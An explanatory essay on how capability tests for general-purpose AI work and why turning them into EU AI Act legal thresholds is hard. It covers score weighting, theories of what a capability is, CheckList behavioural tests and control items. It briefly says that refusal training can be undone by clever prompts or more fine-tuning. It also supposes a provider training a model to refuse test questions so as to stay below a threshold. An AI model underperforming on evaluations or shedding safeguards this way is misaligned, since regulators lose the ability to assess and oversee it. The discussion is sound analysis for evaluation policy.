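# Capability tests for general-purpose AI and the problem of turning them into legal thresholds

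## What are capability tests, and what would a regulator use them to decide?

A capability test for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of questions or tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that measures how well the model does a particular kind of work, such as translating contracts or finding security holes in software. Developers use these tests to compare models and find weak spots. Regulators could use them to decide which models should be subject to stricter rules. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, places heavier duties on the companies behind the most capable models. Regulators currently identify those models mostly by the amount of computation used to train them. It is an open question whether test scores could replace or supplement that measure.

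The heavier duties apply only to *general-purpose AI models*. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however large it is. Nor is one that can only play chess or only forecast the weather.

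The breadth of these models also makes them hard to test. A few hundred games will show how well a chess program plays. But nobody can write down everything a GPT model might do, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that it cannot feasibly list the capabilities that would make a model general-purpose. Any test therefore covers only a sample, chosen by people, of what the model can do.

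### From one question to a score

The smallest unit of a test is the *test item*, which is one question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. For example, "What is 17 times 24?" is a test item if 408 is scored as right and any other answer as wrong. A *benchmark* is a fixed, shared set of items that people use to compare models, usually by one overall score. A typical benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

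The usual overall score is *accuracy*, the number of right answers divided by the number of items. A model that gets 150 items right out of 200 has an accuracy of 75%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) formally divides testing into three steps. The tester selects items, scores the model's answer to each, and aggregates the item scores into one number. To calculate accuracy, the tester selects every item, scores each answer 1 or 0, and takes the mean. A tester who did any of these steps differently could get a different number for the same model.

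Many tasks have no single right answer, so testers can't score them by counting correct answers. They often score a translation by how close it is to a human translation, and a summary by how much it overlaps with a reference summary. These scales have no common unit. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a community project that pooled tests from many contributors, faced this problem. It concluded that one composite score across all its tasks would be "neither meaningful nor informative", and grouped the results by ability.

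### What an average leaves out

*Fine-grained* testing groups results in this way. The tester reports a separate score for each narrow capability, alongside or in place of the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items on finding security holes in software and 100 on translating contracts. Model A gets 90% of the security items right and 30% of the translation items. Model B gets 60% on both.

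Each model answered 120 of 200 items correctly, so they tie at 60% accuracy. But model B is clearly the better choice for a law firm that needs contracts translated, and model A is the better choice for someone trying to break into a bank's servers. The models have the same average but different *profiles*, and for most practical purposes people need to know the profile.

Real models differ in this way too. *TIDE* (2026) sorts benchmark questions into a tree of increasingly narrow capabilities, choosing the branches based on where the models succeed and fail. Leading models with similar overall scores differed much more on the narrowest capabilities. On MMLU-Pro questions about microeconomic market reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 differed by 16.7 (presumably percentage points). On DROP, a reading benchmark whose questions often call for arithmetic, GPT-5.4 did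 worse than the older GPT-5.2 at computation with large numbers, by 41.2. The size of these gaps is less certain than the figures suggest, because a method that draws its branches around differences between models tends to find big gaps, and on a branch with few questions some of the gap may be luck.

Categories that the tester fixes in advance are less exposed to that worry. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses questions written to fit a taxonomy of areas and competencies. On its machine learning benchmark, an open model called DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B did well in most areas but came last among the open models in online and sequential learning. The paper also ranks the models by average accuracy and by accuracy on each competency, and for many competencies the two rankings did not match perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it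 sounds, since chance alone would prevent a perfect match.

How often an average score misleads depends on the benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models from five families performed across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks, and found large variation. The overall score was a fair summary when performance was even, but was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model was when performance was uneven. In the uneven cases, the score also changed substantially when the researchers trimmed subdomains that had more than their share of questions. Subdomain scores are therefore needed to tell whether an average is a fair summary.

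### What the regulator has to decide

Under the AI Act, every *provider* of a general-purpose AI model has some duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is headquartered. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate those models (including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on against theft and misuse.

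Who falls into this second group depends on two definitions. *Systemic risk* is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's examples are models that make it easier to produce chemical or biological weapons and autonomous models that people fail to control. *High-impact capabilities* are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A *legal trigger* is a condition that, once met, puts a model or its provider under extra duties.

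The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole power to enforce these rules against providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office, which is legally part of the Commission, does the day-to-day work. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers whose models are near the threshold therefore have good reason to care exactly where it is set.

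For now, the line depends mostly on *training compute*, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training uses arithmetic to adjust them repeatedly in response to data. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one elementary calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. (Computer makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total.) The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A machine doing a billion calculations a second would need more than 300 million years to reach that total.

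Training compute is a practical measure because it reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and a provider can estimate it before training begins. But it measures what goes into a model, and one provider may get a stronger model from less compute than another uses. This is presumably why the European Commission describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

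EU legislators wanted to improve on the compute threshold in the long run. *Recital 111*, a passage in the AI Act's preamble, states that benchmarks and indicators of capability should supplement the threshold, and that all of these tools should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has since assembled a pool of outside experts to work on methods. The Commission published their six reports in October 2025, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities and another on what safety benchmarks can contribute to judging systemic risk.

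### One answer from many numbers

Capability tests are hard to turn into legal triggers because they give many graded results, one for each capability, while a legal trigger has to give a single yes or no. A provider either has a duty, such as reporting incidents, or does not. Each test result also holds only for the items, instruction wording and tools used in the test, and for the amount of room the model had to work through a problem.

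That single answer also has to be stable, because a company planning a release cannot work with a legal status that changes when someone reruns the test with a slightly different prompt. The regulator and the provider both need to be able to check it, preferably without months of argument. (The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" for the earlier question of which models count as general-purpose.) The answer also has to relate to harm, so a law should not single out a model for translating contracts well.

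The definition of high-impact capabilities is also harder to apply because it compares a model with the most advanced models, which keep changing. The Commission does not read the definition as a fixed level of capability. A score that puts a model among the leaders this year may be ordinary next year, even if the model has not changed.

Even with perfectly reliable scores for models A and B, the regulator would still need a rule for combining each model's two scores into one. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight on finding security holes, and 1 − *w* the weight on translation. Model A's combined score is 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*), or 30 + 60*w*. Model B's is 60 whatever the weight. The table shows some rules that a regulator might reasonably pick, and which models would carry the extra duties under each rule if the threshold were 55% or 65%.

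| Rule for combining the two scores | Model A | Model B | Over a 55% line | Over a 65% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (*w* = 0.5) | 60% | 60% | Both | Neither |
| Security counts for three quarters | 75% | 60% | Both | A only |
| Security counts for one quarter | 45% | 60% | B only | Neither |
| Best single score | 90% | 60% | Both | A only |
| Weakest single score | 30% | 60% | B only | Neither |

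The table includes every possible outcome (both models, neither, only A, only B), even though the models and their test results are the same throughout. The position of the threshold and the choice of rule both affect the outcome, but the choice of rule is much easier to overlook.

The weighting is especially easy to overlook when it comes from the number of questions of each kind in the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark had 300 security items and only 100 translation items. Model A would get 300 of the 400 right and model B 240, giving plain accuracies of 75% and 60%, as in the second row of the table. A regulator who adopted this benchmark would have decided, quite possibly without noticing, that security counts three times as much as translation. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in existing benchmarks by subject, skill and format, and found that the ranking of real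 models can also change under plausible reweightings of the parts.

A regulator that applies a threshold to each score separately is still choosing a way to combine them. "Regulate any model that exceeds 65% on any capability" is the rule in the fourth row. It is a strict rule, because the more capabilities the testers measure, the more chances a model has to cross the threshold.

There is a case for several of these rules. If the worry is that someone will use a model to break into computer systems, the best single score looks like the right measure, at least among capabilities that could do damage, because model A's poor translation does not reduce that risk. If the worry is about models that can do a bit of everything and end up inside thousands of products, the weakest score or the average looks more sensible, and model B is the greater concern. Under the legal definition, a model has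 high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the definition leaves open whether it must match them on every capability, on average, or on one that matters. The preamble's call for tools that predict both generality and systemic risk does not help much either, because in this example model B is more general and model A poses the greater risk of a cyberattack.

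## What does it mean to say that a model has a capability?

A test score records what a model did on particular questions, while a claim about capability is about what the model *can* do, including on questions nobody has put to it yet. Some researchers treat a capability as a written description of the behaviour they expect. Others treat it as what the model would do if it "tried", or as a hidden trait that explains its successes and failures. The difference matters to a regulator because the same test results can show that a model has a capability in one sense and lacks it in another.

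### A description of expected behaviour

Software engineers write specifications of how a program should behave in particular situations. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2023) applies this practice to machine learning. It defines a capability, roughly, as a fine-grained specification of the behaviour people expect from a model.

The main example is a program that detects pedestrians for an automated vehicle. If its developers train and test it only on sunny-day pictures, it may score very well and still cause accidents when the weather changes. So the developers list narrower expectations, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs, coping with extreme weather and detecting people of all ages. They then build a set of test items for each expectation. They can collect new photographs of people in wheelchairs, alter sunny pictures to look rainy,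 or sort their existing test pictures by the pedestrian's age.

An ordinary program violates its specification as soon as it gives one wrong output. That standard would be useless for a model, which learns from examples and is expected to make occasional mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore measure a *failure rate*, the share of a capability's test items that the model gets wrong. A detector that misses 30 of 200 wheelchair users has a failure rate of 15%. They call a capability a "soft lower bound" on behaviour because one miss does not breach it, although a high failure rate points to a systematic weakness.

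Outsiders can check a specification of this kind, which is a large advantage in law. But someone still has to decide how much failure is tolerable, and a 15% failure rate might be fine for sorting holiday photographs but terrible for driving. A low failure rate also doesn't show why the model succeeds. The detector might find wheelchair users by recognising hospital car parks in the background. Yang and colleagues would say that such a model lacks another capability, the ability to ignore the background, and would write tests for it, but this works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

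### What the model would do if it "tried"

A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. According to one old idea in philosophy, she has it because she would succeed if she tried. Harding and Sharadin's *conditional analysis* (2024) adapts this idea to language models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites them for the underlying distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (successfully showing it).

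Under the conditional analysis, a model can do X if there are test conditions in which, over many questions, its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X. These conditions include the wording of the instructions, the tools available and the method for picking each next word. *Elicitation* means using such conditions to bring out what a model can do.

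Harding and Sharadin need much less than a goal to say that a model is "trying" to add. For them, it depends mostly on how the output responds when a tester changes the question. The output should change if the tester changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, but stay the same if the tester only replaces "+" with "plus". The word "trying" may still sound suspicious. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" for describing models as if they had beliefs and goals when the findings do not justify it.

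Suppose a tester tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it was not "trying" to add. A model that answers 56 to the first sum and 57 to the second, however the tester words them, is "trying" to add and failing.

Developers use *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model, to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. Under the conditional analysis, this usually leaves the capability in place and reduces how often the model "tries". Harding and Sharadin's evidence is that a clever prompt, or a little more fine-tuning, can bring the harmful output back. So a model's refusal to explain how to make a poison is not evidence that the model can't explain it. If a developer adds a filter that blocks every harmful answer, the model still has the capability, although the finished product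 does not.

A few worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, and an instruction to work step by step makes success more likely once the model is attempting it. Giving every model the same prompt favours whichever model that prompt happens to suit. A fairer comparison tests each model under the best conditions for it and excludes answers that did not come from "trying", such as those that merely repeat a solution in the prompt.

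One difficulty is that if refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could produce hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the capability, even though it might still succeed if it "tried". Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model. A more serious difficulty for a regulator is that one successful prompt can show that a model has a capability, but no finite number of failed prompts can rule it out.

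### A trait behind the scores

Psychologists infer traits that they can't observe directly, such as verbal ability, from patterns of right and wrong answers. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) recommends the same approach for AI and illustrates it with mazes. A tester could report the percentage of mazes a program solves or the size of the largest maze it solves reliably. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test would raise the percentage without changing the largest size.

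*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes two virtual agents, Thursday and MadStorks, that had similar success rates on a set of navigation tasks (0.30 and 0.28) and similar visual ability. But its statistical analysis estimated that Thursday had much more navigation ability, and attributed Thursday's low score to a bias related to whether the goal started on the agent's left or right. Removing the bias would make Thursday a much better navigator than its score suggests.

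Burden considers the trait view broadly equivalent to the conditional analysis. The two are close, but the conditional analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, while a trait comes in degrees. For example, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets a model's ability at the level of demand where it succeeds half the time. Measuring traits requires a good theory of what makes a task demanding. With a bad theory, testers will precisely measure something other than the ability they intended to measure.

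### One model, two ways of asking

*Show Your Work* (2021) fine-tuned language models on sums of up to eight digits, training some to write out the steps of long addition and others to give the answer directly. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out the steps could do the sums, while even the largest of the others failed. However, this compares different models, since the two groups were trained differently.

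The problem has shrunk since then, but it had not disappeared by 2025. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of up to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The researchers tried several other prompts and none did significantly better, so rewording the question does not always fix the problem. Multiplication shows the effect of written reasoning more clearly. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models multiplied very badly unless they could write out long chains of reasoning, using 5,000 to 30,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per calculation.

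Suppose a model gets 12% of 20-digit sums right when a tester simply asks for the answer, and 96% when the tester tells it to work step by step. Does it have the capability to add 20-digit numbers?

Under the specification view, whether the model has the capability depends on what the specification includes. The model does not meet the specification "adds 20-digit numbers when asked for just the answer", because it fails 88% of the time. It meets "adds 20-digit numbers when told to work step by step", if a failure rate of 4% is tolerable. If a specification leaves out the instructions, whether the model meets it is undetermined until somebody chooses a prompt.

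Under the conditional analysis the model has the capability, because one set of conditions is enough. But it may not really be adding. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) examined models trained on written-out additions and found that they succeeded only where every step had appeared in the training data. One of them failed on 47 + 48. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) reports that there is research evidence both that models generalise addition and that they memorise it. A model can memorise the steps and still be adding, though. Column addition requires only a table of 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. A model that knows the whole table and chains the steps correctly is adding in much the same way as a schoolchild, while a model with gaps in its table is not.

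On the trait view, the question is how much ability the model has, and the answer depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose the model makes errors independently in each column. Getting 12% of 20-digit sums right when asked plainly then means getting about 90% of columns right, since 0.9^20 is about 0.12. Getting 96% right when working step by step means getting about 99.8% of columns right. At those rates, the model would succeed half the time on sums of six or seven digits with the first prompt and on sums of nearly 350 digits with the second. A tester therefore has to fix the prompt before reporting a single figure for the model's addition ability.

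Adding 20-digit numbers also probably takes no more mathematical ability than adding short ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that a question requiring ten correct simple additions is harder than a single addition, although the quantitative reasoning is the same. They record the extra difficulty separately, as "volume". On their scales, failing a very long sum would be weak evidence that a model is bad at quantitative reasoning.

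### How narrow is one capability?

"Arithmetic", "addition" and "addition of 20-digit numbers" could each count as a capability, and a model might do well on one and badly on another. Yang and colleagues notice the same nesting in language, where understanding double negation is a specific capability within the general one of understanding negation. Broad capabilities are easier to reuse across tasks, while narrow ones capture details that matter in one context but mislead in others. For example, "cold" is praise in a review of a refrigerator but not in a review of a thermos flask. Yang and colleagues leave open how broadly to define a capability and expect the answer to depend on the use.

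That is reasonable for an engineer who knows the use, but it is not much help for a general-purpose model, whose provider doesn't know what most customers will do with it. Zhou and colleagues come closer to a rule. They treat two dimensions as redundant if nobody can construct a question that demands a lot of one and little of the other. Logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs are clearly distinct by this test, because a puzzle about sets can demand a lot of logic without any insight into anyone's mind. They end up with 18 dimensions of demand, including volume and how unusual a task is.

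The rule prevents double counting but doesn't specify when to stop dividing capabilities. Sums with many carries differ from sums with none, for example, so addition could be divided further. I expect a regulator to stop when further division no longer changes its predictions about harm, although finding that point takes evidence. Each split also makes a legal threshold based on the best single score stricter.

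### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model that can write a threatening letter may rarely write one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a *propensity* as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender, and so will make bad assignments that it had the capability to avoid.

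They also describe the difference mathematically. More of a capability never hurts. If θ is the model's ability and *b* is the difficulty of a question, the chance of success is

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and *a* controls how sharply success rises with ability. When θ equals *b*, the chance is one half. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure, so θ now stands for the strength of the tendency and each question has an ideal band from *l* to *u*:

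P = *A* σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) σ(*a*(*u* − θ)).

The factor *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. If *u* grows without limit, so that no amount is too much, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

A model's attitude to risk, for example, can lead it to choose a worse bet even if it can calculate what each bet is worth. It might be offered a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the option worth $15.

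Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a propensity, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. The gain seems to be uneven. Romero and colleagues report that it appeared for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the passage. Their own battery covers 28 propensities and is at an early stage. One model wrote each question for a target band, and another estimated the band from the finished question. The two bands matched exactly for only 30.5% of questions, though both ends were within one level for 83.2%.

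Some would object to the word "propensity" because, as *Lessons from a Chimp* notes, it suggests voluntary or spontaneous behaviour, which a test with a leading prompt can't show. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can reply that they mean only a systematic tendency, not a motive. But their experiments shifted these tendencies by prompting, so a report of a propensity needs to state the test conditions just as much as a report of a capability does.

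### Do tests create the capabilities they report?

Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), calls capabilities "contested constructions" rather than fixed properties that exist before anyone measures them, because companies with a stake in the result choose the tests, name them and publicise the scores. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, for instance, it claimed a "general" capability and supported the claim with a score of 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Few people would accept a multiple-choice exam as sufficient evidence that a person is generally capable.

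Grill also calls capabilities "situated accomplishments", because success depends on the people around the model. Users swap prompting tricks online, such as promising a chatbot a tip, and one person got ChatGPT to identify an illness that doctors had missed. The same chatbot might give another patient useless advice. He would rename "accuracy" as "test agreement" and "emotion recognition" as "expression classification", so that the names describe only what the tests measure.

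Grill is clearly right that choices about testing can produce an apparent capability. In the addition example, a modest improvement in accuracy on each column, from 90% to 99.8%, raises the score from 12% to 96% when the tester gives no credit for partly correct sums. Grill cites research that makes the same point about "emergent" capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, but may do so because of the choice of metric.

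Burden, writing about abstract traits in general, observes that gravity and intelligence are constructs, and that scientists justify a construct by checking it. Capabilities can be checked too, so they need not be only a matter of who has the power to define them. The main check is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, which shows that the test is invalid for dogs, not that dogs have no intelligence. One sign of validity is that the scores predict results on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that their demand levels predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried, which would be hard to explain if the levels were only marketing.

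The conditional analysis can also account for the user's skill. A beginner may fail where an expert succeeds with the same model, so a claim about what the model can do is separate from a claim about what a particular person can do with it. Neither reply addresses Grill's complaint about who controls the tests, and good statistics alone won't fix that.

### The account that a legal definition needs

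The EU places extra duties on models with high-impact capabilities because of what people may be able to get those models to do, so I think the legal meaning of "capability" has to come from the conditional analysis. If the definition counted only what a model does when a tester asks plainly, a provider could stay below the threshold by training its model to refuse the test questions, and anyone with a better prompt could recover the capability after release.

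On its own, though, that definition would be unworkable, because a provider could never prove that its model lacks a capability. The law, or the guidance under it, would have to define which instructions and tools count, how many attempts and tokens are allowed, and what failure rate is tolerable. That would amount to a specification in Yang and colleagues' sense, with strong elicitation built in. The trait view supplies a common scale for comparing a model with the most advanced ones, but only once those conditions are fixed.

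It matters who writes that list of conditions. Grill worries about companies that choose tests to make their models look impressive, but a provider whose model is near a legal threshold would have good reason to choose conditions that make it look less capable.

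## How do checklists and behavioural test suites measure a capability?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a method for writing test items that check a model against the behaviour the tester expects. The method produces a *behavioural test suite*, a set of test items grouped by the capability they are meant to check. The tester looks only at the model's inputs and outputs, so the method also works on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. Yang and colleagues credit this work with popularising the word "capability" among people who test models.

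### A grid of capabilities and test types

The tester draws a grid with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test, then fills in as many cells as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start with, including vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, the names of people and places, the order of events, negation, and working out who "he" or "she" refers to. Testers are supposed to add their own.

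The three columns are easiest to explain with *sentiment analysis*, the task of labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of easy items with known answers, such as "This was a good flight", which a model should label as positive. The items are deliberately easy because a model can often handle a long, complicated review by some shortcut, while a short sentence makes it more obvious when the model lacks the basic skill.

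An *invariance test* changes part of the input that shouldn't affect the output. The tester takes a real tweet to an airline, replaces "Cuba" with "Canada", and checks that the label stays the same. A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the model rate it as more positive. Both tests compare the model's outputs before and after the change, so nobody has to label the original tweets by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the model's score moved by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the items with a swapped location and 34.6% of those with an added negative phrase.

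Writing hundreds of items by hand is slow, so CheckList uses templates. One template for negation is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and the tester lists words for each gap. Four negations ("didn't", "can't say I" and so on), five verbs and ten things give 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences. A language model can suggest words for a gap, and the tester throws out the ones that don't fit.

These 200 sentences provide far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. If a model misreads "can't say I" but handles the other three negations correctly, it will fail 50 items, and the tester will report a 25% failure rate that comes from a single mistake.

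### One row of the grid

Google's model failed 76.4% of the items from the negation template, which are sentences like "I didn't love the food". The table shows failure rates on four other negation tests, all of them minimum functionality tests. BERT and RoBERTa are early language models, and Ribeiro and colleagues used versions fine-tuned on film reviews. The other three models are commercial products.

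| Example item | Right label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | Neutral | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
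| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The tests date from November 2019, with similar results the following April, so they are not evidence of how the products these companies sell today perform. They still show how misleading it can be to talk about a single failure rate for negation, since RoBERTa's ranges from 2.6% to 95.4%.

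Most of the 95.4% failure rate also comes from RoBERTa's trouble with neutral sentences, rather than with negation. It failed 81.8% of neutral sentences that contained no negation, such as "The company is Australian", because its training data had only positive and negative labels. A tester who saw only the second row of the table would wrongly attribute these failures to negation.

Ordinary benchmark scores had not revealed most of these problems. BERT and RoBERTa were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the sentences in their usual benchmark that contained negation. Presumably other words in a natural review often indicate the sentiment, so a model can get the label right without relying much on "not".

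Ribeiro and colleagues found the same gap in other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa had surpassed human accuracy on a benchmark for spotting duplicate questions. But BERT failed 98% of items where the two questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm.

The words in a template can matter as much as its structure. Given sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, a larger BERT model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the man and woman swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. Both sets test negation with the same grammar, and the difference comes from a stereotype about doctors.

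### Does the grid help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment model in the table. The team already tested its model extensively, including on negation, and had fixed many customer-reported bugs. It came up with roughly 30 new tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. The result is encouraging but anecdotal, since there was no comparison group.

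The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with some experience of language technology each spent two hours testing a model that spots duplicate questions. Six got no guidance, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got the descriptions and the template tools. The table gives the average for each group.

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
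|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list more than doubled the number of bugs people found. Adding the templates multiplied the items by about 40 but yielded less than one extra bug per person, and with six people in each group, this difference could easily be chance. The participants rated the severity of the bugs they had found, but a new person who rated them separately gave nearly identical results.

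The row for capabilities tested is a little worrying for anyone hoping to build a legal test this way, because people with the list tested what was on it, while those without one mostly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms.

### Do the scores predict anything?

Finding bugs is useful to a developer, but a regulator would also want capability scores to predict what a model does in situations nobody tested. Yang and colleagues tried this kind of prediction on a small scale. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training). The resulting sentiment models were about equally accurate on home and kitchen reviews but differed in accuracy on ten other domains, such as film and television.

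For each of these domains, Yang and colleagues fitted a linear equation that relates accuracy there to accuracy at home and to scores on eight capabilities:

accuracy elsewhere = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × accuracy at home + *c*₁*s*₁ + … + *c*₈*s*₈.

Here *s*₁ to *s*₈ are a model's capability scores, and the *b*s and *c*s are fitted parameters. The researchers then checked whether the capability scores improved the *adjusted R²*, the share of the variation between models that the equation accounts for, reduced to allow for the number of terms. The reduction is needed because adding any term, even a column of random numbers, tends to improve the raw fit. With 100 models and nine terms, a raw share of 30% becomes an adjusted share of 23%.

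The capability scores significantly improved the fit in five of the ten domains. Neither scores on random subsets of the reviews nor random noise helped in the same way, so the content of the capability tests seems to matter. The improvement also tended to be larger for domains that were less like kitchen reviews. Yang and colleagues guess that when two domains are very similar, accuracy in one already predicts accuracy in the other almost completely.

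This result is promising for a modest experiment, but it falls far short of what a regulator needs. Half the domains showed no significant gain. The equation was tested on the same models it was fitted to, so the result shows a correlation, not a successful forecast. All 100 models were near-copies of each other, while a regulator has to compare models that different companies built in different ways.

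Yang and colleagues searched the reviews for keywords instead of using templates, and counted every review that contained a keyword as a test item. Two of their eight capabilities were versions of negation. The keywords for one, "not" and "n't", appeared in 51.6% of the reviews. The keywords for the other, "no", "never", "neither", "nobody", "none", "nor" and "nothing", appeared in 18.7%.

Two testers could therefore report failure rates for "negation" based on very different sets of reviews. The broad list was too broad. It selected half of all kitchen reviews, and that half looks much like kitchen reviews in general, so the score adds little information beyond overall accuracy. It also catches sentences like "I have not tried the lid yet", where the negation has no bearing on whether the customer is happy. A narrower list for another capability, with phrases such as "would have" and "should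 have", selected only 3.6% of the reviews and was more informative.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

RoBERTa failed items about negation for a reason that had little to do with negation, and a model can also pass for the wrong reason. Psychologists who study animals and children have dealt with this problem for over a century. In a blog post for a Cambridge research centre, Voudouris recalls a cat that the biologist George Romanes described in 1892. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing off the doorpost. It might have understood the latch, copied people, or learned by trial and error which movements worked on that door. Testing the cat on a slightly different door might settle the question, while repeating the test on the same door would not.

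The different door is a *control item*, an item for which the simpler explanation predicts a different result. Invariance tests work similarly. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a competition in which virtual agents had to fetch rewards, and looked at features that should be irrelevant, such as whether the reward was on the left or the right. One agent was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left but bad at reaching those on its right, a difference that couldn't be seen in its overall success rate.

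The best-known recent dispute about control items concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. In the *unexpected-contents test*, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. She reads the label, and the test-taker has to say what she believes is in the bag.

The right answer is chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave this answer with 99% probability, and he concluded that it handled such tests about as well as a nine-year-old child. But a model could also get the item right by repeating whatever is on the label. So Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story in ways that should stop Sam from believing the label:

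| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The label rule predicts these results well, and the theory that GPT-3.5 was tracking Sam's beliefs does not. On the conditional analysis, the model was not "trying" to work out what Sam believed, because its answer stayed the same when her beliefs should have changed. The model did correctly answer a different question about the transparent bag, on what Sam loves eating, but an accidental extra space in the prompt reversed its answer.

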